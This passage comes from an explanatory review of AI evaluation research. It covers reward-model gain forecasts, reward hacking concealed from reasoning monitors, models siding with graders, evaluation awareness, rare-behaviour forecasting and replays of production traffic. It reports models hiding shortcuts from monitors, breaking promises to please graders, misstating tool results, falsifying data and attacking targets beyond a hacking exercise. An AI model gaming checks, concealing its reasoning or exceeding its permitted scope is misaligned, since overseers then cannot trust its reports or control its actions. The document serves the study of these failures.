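Fitting such curves requires optimising first and then measuring the damage. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (October 2026), Choi, Nam and Lee tried to forecast the benefit before optimising, using only human ratings.

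Their method needs a set of items, such as summaries, that at least two people have rated. It describes optimisation as a reweighting in which an item with proxy score r gets a weight proportional to e^(tr). When t is zero all items count equally, and as t increases the high-scoring items count for more. For a small divergence K from equal weights, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

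gain = A√K + BK

Since d is √K, this is the same formula as the best-of-n curve, with A in place of a and −B in place of b. But here both coefficients come from the rated items, before any optimisation. A is √2 times the covariance of proxy scores and human ratings, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy scores. B depends on whether the items with extreme proxy scores are as good as the overall trend implies.

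In an invented example, human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy, so A is 0.71. At K = 0.10, the first term gives a predicted gain of 0.22. If B is −0.3, the second term lowers it to 0.19.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on ratings of summaries, translations and stories. In most tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy and the other raters supplied the ground truth, but in one test the proxy was GPT-4o's scores. The team estimated A and B on 30 percent of the items, forecast the gain on the other 70 percent, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The table gives the average error at K = 0.10. Each column has its own rating scale, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

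| Forecast based on | Summaries, human proxy | Summaries, GPT-4o proxy | Translations | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.085 | 0.015 |
| A alone | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.130 | 0.016 |
| Spread of the scores alone | 0.088 | 0.151 | 0.623 | 0.021 |
| Assumption of no gain | 0.215 | 0.068 | 0.852 | 0.333 |

The last row is the actual average gain, so the full forecast was off by 4 to 17 percent of that gain. Isotonic regression, which Landesberg and Narayan used to calibrate judges, did about as well in a comparison over several distances. The test was fairly easy because the held-out items could share prompts and AI systems with the rated ones.

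The forecast also covers only very small divergences. The team checked it up to 0.10, and even picking the better of two answers usually exceeds that, since it gives a divergence of 0.19 when no scores are tied. Only 4 of the 2,101 best-of-n cases they examined fell within the range. The peak in the best-of-n example above is at more than 60 times that limit, so developers can't use the method to predict where the true reward will start to fall.

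Gains from actual training were harder to forecast, even within the range. The team trained a small chatbot on 968 pairs of answers and used a second reward model, not used in training, as the ground truth. At an average divergence of 0.04, the chatbot gained 0.021 points, about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved. The forecast was off by 0.017 on average, hardly better than the error of 0.021 from predicting no gain. The method looks useful for gentle selection among existing answers, but there is little evidence yet that it can guide training.

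### Shortcuts that went unmentioned

Reward models usually score a chatbot's answer. Developers also read a model's written reasoning to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, it might write a program that contains the expected test results instead of calculating them. Plans for such shortcuts often appear in the reasoning.

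*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

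During training, terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

Penalizing a model when its reasoning mentions a shortcut can train it to stop mentioning the shortcut, even if it has no plan to deceive. Suppose a shortcut always earns 1 point but loses half a point if the reasoning mentions it, and honest work earns 0.6 on average. Mentioning the shortcut then leaves 0.5, less than honest work earns, while using it without mentioning it still earns the full point. Training makes the highest-scoring behavior more common, so the model learns to use the shortcut and leave it out of its reasoning.

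Suppose developers had calibrated a monitor of the model's reasoning before this run. In an invented set of 10,000 tasks, the model takes 1,000 shortcuts and mentions 888 of them. The developers learn from a careful audit that the monitor misses 11.2 percent of the shortcuts, so they divide its count by 0.888. If the 26 percent increase in suspicious features reflects an equal increase in shortcuts, the model takes 1,260 by the end of the run and mentions 801 of them.

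| | Before the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Shortcuts mentioned | 888 | 801 |
| Silent shortcuts | 112 | 459 |
| Estimate from tasks with any mention | 1,000 | 902 |
| Estimate from the frequency of cheating terms | 1,000 | 390 |

A monitor that registers any mention of a shortcut would have shown a 10 percent fall, and one that counts cheating terms would have shown a 61 percent fall, although shortcuts had increased by an estimated 26 percent. The size of that increase is uncertain because the suspicious features used to estimate it are also a proxy. But even if the number of shortcuts had stayed at 1,000, the first monitor would have shown a 28 percent fall.

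To detect the problem, developers would have needed new ground truth from the solutions after the run. More verification beforehand would not have helped, because the calibration was correct then. Li's anchors, the old answers that reveal a change in the judge, would not have helped either, because the monitor didn't change. In a random audit of 1,000 tasks after the run, careful reviewers would find about 126 shortcuts on average, compared with the 90 estimated from the first monitor, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The reviewers would have to recognise shortcuts without using the reasoning.

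Google also did a comparison run in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before. This is fairly strong evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it in the other run, although it comes from only two runs. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The direction of the error was also predictable, because training against a monitor lowers its readings whether or not the behaviour improves. Divergence, by contrast, can make past temperatures look too warm or too cold.

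A model's description of its finished work can be just as misleading. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. peralice at first thought an automated grader had wrongly flagged several solutions as cheating, because the model's description of them sounded innocent. But the code used slightly different numbers from those the model had described, which changed what the solution did. peralice calls the results very tentative.

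### Siding with the grader

Training can also teach a model to aim at the score itself. Such a model behaves well as long as the grader, the automated system that scores its work, rewards good behaviour. Test scores can't distinguish it from a model that aims at what its developers want, just as calibration data can't distinguish two curves that coincide throughout the overlap. The two models behave differently only when the grader's scores depart from what the developers want.

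Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, created such disagreements in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies the same task, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the documents. They used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might not believe the prompt or might recognise the test.

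They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. In one task, the model has made a promise to a supervisor and can finish the work only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
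| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version looks more honest than the early one when the grader rewards honesty, but far less honest when the grader rewards completion. An evaluation that used only the first kind of grader would have shown a large improvement. The documents probably made both versions more honest overall by drawing attention to promises, so the differences are better evidence than the separate percentages.

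The pattern also appeared in choices with no moral content, such as which of two equivalent ways to write a loop. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more often on average when it disagreed with users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied by test. The model's choices changed comparatively little during training when the documents described a disagreement between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved. It is therefore unlikely that later versions had just become more responsive to documents in general.

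The team also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Reversing the grader's preferences changed the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the behaviour of a version trained in reward hacking by 86 points.

Reading the models' reasoning would reveal only some of this. In tests designed to elicit the behaviour, two versions of o3 wrote about a grader in 30 to 32 percent of cases but acted to satisfy one in 39 to 42 percent, so they sometimes did so without mentioning it. Punishing the bad behaviour may not stop it either. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model might learn only that graders penalise the behaviour in that setting, and continue to follow graders elsewhere.

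A follow-up, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as pleasing the grader. More varied training could therefore make this failure more likely, even though more varied calibration data made deception probes more reliable.

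## Behaviour in tests compared with behaviour in use

A company has no real conversations to audit at random before it releases a model, so it has to use audited tests to predict how the model will behave in ordinary use. The model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness".

### Telling tests from real conversations

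In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use, asking nine models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing) in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the reply would be used or graded. The model's score for the transcript was the share of its answers that indicated a test. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

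The results depend on the choice of questions and transcripts. The questions that Needham and colleagues picked for GPT-4.1 understated other models' ability by up to 0.08. Among the real conversations, the model that wrote the replies accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in scores. Every judging model, including OpenAI's and Google's, rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Comparing tests of one model with real conversations from another therefore partly measures a difference in style.

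OpenAI found a much sharper separation between its usual tests and its users' conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify both. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from each group of tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified involved homework or people trying out the model.

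A model's activations also differ between tests and use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could separate test prompts from real ones in models of every size and design it examined. This is weak evidence that the models have a concept of being tested, because benchmark questions differ from users' messages in many other ways that a probe could detect.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

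In most of these experiments, researchers asked the model directly. To find out whether a model thinks about tests unprompted, they usually read its written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, includes results from Apollo Research. Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41 percent of samples, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. The figure rose to 51 percent when Astra reasoned for as long as possible.

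Astra behaved well in some of Apollo's tests. In one simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given how often the model recognised the tests.

The uncertainty is easy to see in a formula. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share q of the tests it recognises and a share p of ordinary conversations, and treats a test it doesn't recognise like an ordinary conversation. If it recognises a share a of the tests, then

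misbehaviour rate in tests = aq + (1 − a)p

Say it recognises 90 percent of the tests and misbehaves in 0.29 percent of them overall. Very different rates in ordinary use fit that result:

| Rate in recognised tests (q) | Rate in ordinary use (p) |
|---|---|
| 0.10% | 2.00% |
| 0.29% | 0.29% |
| 0.30% | 0.20% |

In the first row, the model behaves better when it recognises a test. In the second, recognition makes no difference, so the test result is correct even though the model recognises nearly every test. If it recognised all of them, the result would contain no information about p without an assumption about how recognition affects behaviour.

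A model may also behave worse in tests, as in the third row, because it may be careless if it thinks nothing is real. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to insert malicious code into someone else's software project. This happened in only 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the Institute could not tell how much this influenced its behaviour.

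A model can also be wrong about whether its environment is simulated. According to the Institute, in earlier security incidents models from other developers incorrectly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then went beyond what they were allowed to do. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models in cybersecurity tests.

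To show that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary that recognition while keeping the task the same. Li and colleagues cite several studies that did this by altering the activations associated with test awareness, which changed how safely the models behaved. These studies are the best evidence of a causal effect, although altering activations may change other things too.

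Written reasoning gives weaker evidence, because a model may leave out some of its reasons and can recognise a test without mentioning it. Williams and colleagues had a monitor rate from 0 to 100 how much thoughts about grading or oversight had influenced GPT-5.2's decisions. The average was 51 in tests for scheming and 73 in tests for reward hacking, but less than 0.1 in real conversations.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a human reader rated how aware models seemed of being tested, from 0 to 1. For Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the average rating fell from 0.53 in ordinary tests to 0.20 in more realistic ones, but the reader rated only 25 of its transcripts.

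### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare behaviour if it is too small. Safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send popular models billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the worst results from a small sample to predict the worst result in a much larger one.

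A language model's answers vary, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on another try. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that a query produces the behaviour in question, for example by repeating the query many times. These estimates can show that some queries are riskier than others, even when every query in the sample got a safe answer the first time.

The forecast then takes four steps:

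1. Convert each query's p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate the share of queries in the sample that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, that share is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest.
3. Fit a straight line relating the logarithm of this share to the score.
4. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, find the score at which the line gives a share of 1 in n, and convert that score back into a probability.

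Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, is the reason to expect a straight line. For many kinds of data, the largest values in big samples follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which the line in step 3 is nearly straight at the high end.

In an invented example with 1,000 queries, the tenth riskiest has a p of 0.034 percent, so −log p is 8. The riskiest has a p of 1.8 percent, so −log p is 4. A straight line through these two points means −log p halves whenever the number of queries grows tenfold.

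| Number of queries | −log p of the riskiest | p of the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.034% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 36.8% |

No query in the sample produced the behaviour in 50 tries, but the forecast is that one query in 100,000 will produce it more than a third of the time. The forecast is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the sample. If the riskiest one had a p of 0.7 percent instead of 1.8 percent, that rate would be 14 percent. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

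A behaviour can also become likely even when no single query is high-risk. If each of 10,000 queries has a 0.01 percent chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63 percent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. When the behaviour was one specific harmful sentence, the forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. But 72 percent of the first method's forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some very large misses must have raised its average error. Its forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve,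 which matters because underestimates give false reassurance.

A smaller experiment was closer to real use because it counted any answer that contained a key piece of the dangerous information. The forecasts were off by 17 percentage points on average. In three-quarters of cases, they were right about whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

The team also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions, depending on its standing instructions. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average. Forecasts are most useful when no instructions in the sample have made the bad option the more likely choice, and in those cases the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 points for the bell-curve forecast.

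None of these forecasts went beyond about a thousand times the size of the sample. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, and in the invented example the line would put the riskiest query at 94 percent. Nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. Researchers face the same difficulty when they use TEX86 for seas hotter than any today. The method also assumes that the sample and the later queries come from the same population. That assumption fails if people change how they attack a model or find new uses for it.

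### Replaying real conversations

In December 2025, Williams and two other researchers at OpenAI proposed building tests from production traffic, meaning people's conversations with a released model. Williams and a larger team, including the other two, then turned this into a forecasting method. They take real conversations with the current model, remove names and other identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. A language-model judge checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies showing each kind is the forecast for that kind. After release, the same judge scores replies from the new model's real conversations.

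The main check was on GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. The team finalized its forecasts after the release but before looking at the results, then compared them with about 700,000 real conversations. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
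| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The largest error was for calculator hacking, which means using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to have done a search. The forecast rate was too low by a factor of 21. But across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases, which the team analysed in hindsight, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rates. Forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

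That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. A forecast that assumed no change from GPT-5.2's rates did about as well overall. The replay forecast was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a no-change forecast is bound to do badly in those cases, and nobody knows before release which rates will change.

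The replays were more clearly useful for predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Over the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the right direction in 12 of them, and OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7.

To trace the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after its release, so the users and topics matched exactly. Most of the large errors remained, including the one for calculator hacking, so they came from a mismatch between the replay software and the real product. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

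GPT-5.2 also classified only 5.1 percent of replays as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. However, in that experiment GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations and might notice that the earlier replies aren't its own. Li and colleagues found that differences between models' conversations remained detectable even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages.

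### Agents are harder to replay

An agent runs commands, edits files and contacts other services, so a replay has to supply realistic results without letting an unreleased model act on live systems. Williams and colleagues gave another language model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of earlier commands and access to read-only versions of network services, and had it simulate the results. A judge then tried to tell real endings from simulated ones. When the simulator had all these resources, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without them, the judge did so 11.6 percent of the time.

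OpenAI used this method to test GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 53 percent reduction. With so few flags, the true reduction could plausibly be between about 30 and 70 percent.

Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of these replays, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original conversations. Several models had produced the original conversations, so the higher rate in Astra's replays doesn't show whether the simulation was recognisable or Astra mentions tests more often. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness that Astra didn't write down could still explain the improvement, since the same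 system card reports that its reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

### Who checked the forecasts

OpenAI produced the ground truth for GPT-5.4 by running its own judge, GPT-5 Thinking, on its own users' conversations. Using the same judge before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but the comparison can't reveal errors the judge makes both times. Suppose 40 replies in 100,000 contain a certain kind of deception and the judge finds half of them. A perfect replay then gives a forecast of 20 and a measured rate of 20, although the true rate is 40. For some kinds of misbehaviour the judge relies on the model's written reasoning, so both rates could fall if the model learned to conceal its intentions.

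The comparison therefore tests whether rates from replays carry over to real use, as measured by one judge. People would have to audit a random sample of the real replies to find out whether those rates are correct. The sample of conversations also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

Outside researchers can make rougher forecasts of misbehaviour from public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent conversations. In 64 percent of comparisons, the forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often. Researchers could make such forecasts for any company's model, but they would need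 the company's measured rates to check them.

### What the check means for the next model

Three releases are a short record. The 60 comparisons between forecast and measured rates aren't independent, because a fault in the replay software or a change in the users can affect many kinds of misbehaviour at once. The models also all came from one family and were released within about seven months. If the next model differs from its predecessor by a similar amount and people use it in similar ways, it is reasonable to expect forecasts to be off by a factor of two to five, and occasionally by much more.

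The record is of little use for predicting how a model with new abilities will behave. People who know that a model can run their business accounts will give it new tasks, which a replay of old conversations can't include. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after such a change. The GPT-5.4 check also doesn't show that the forecast of Astra's behaviour was accurate, because that forecast concerned a different kind of work and used simulated tools.

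A judge can only count misbehaviour that somebody has defined, so OpenAI also uses an automated search for unfamiliar problems. In hindsight, that search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but the team had no other new misbehaviour to test it on. A search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. The team calculated that this search would reliably find only behaviour that occurs in at least 3 of every 100,000 replies, assuming it never overlooks a behaviour that appears ten times or more.

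A replay usually misses rarer failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Jones and colleagues' extrapolation method could in principle estimate such low rates from a replay, but they tested it on queries written by a language model, not on real conversations.
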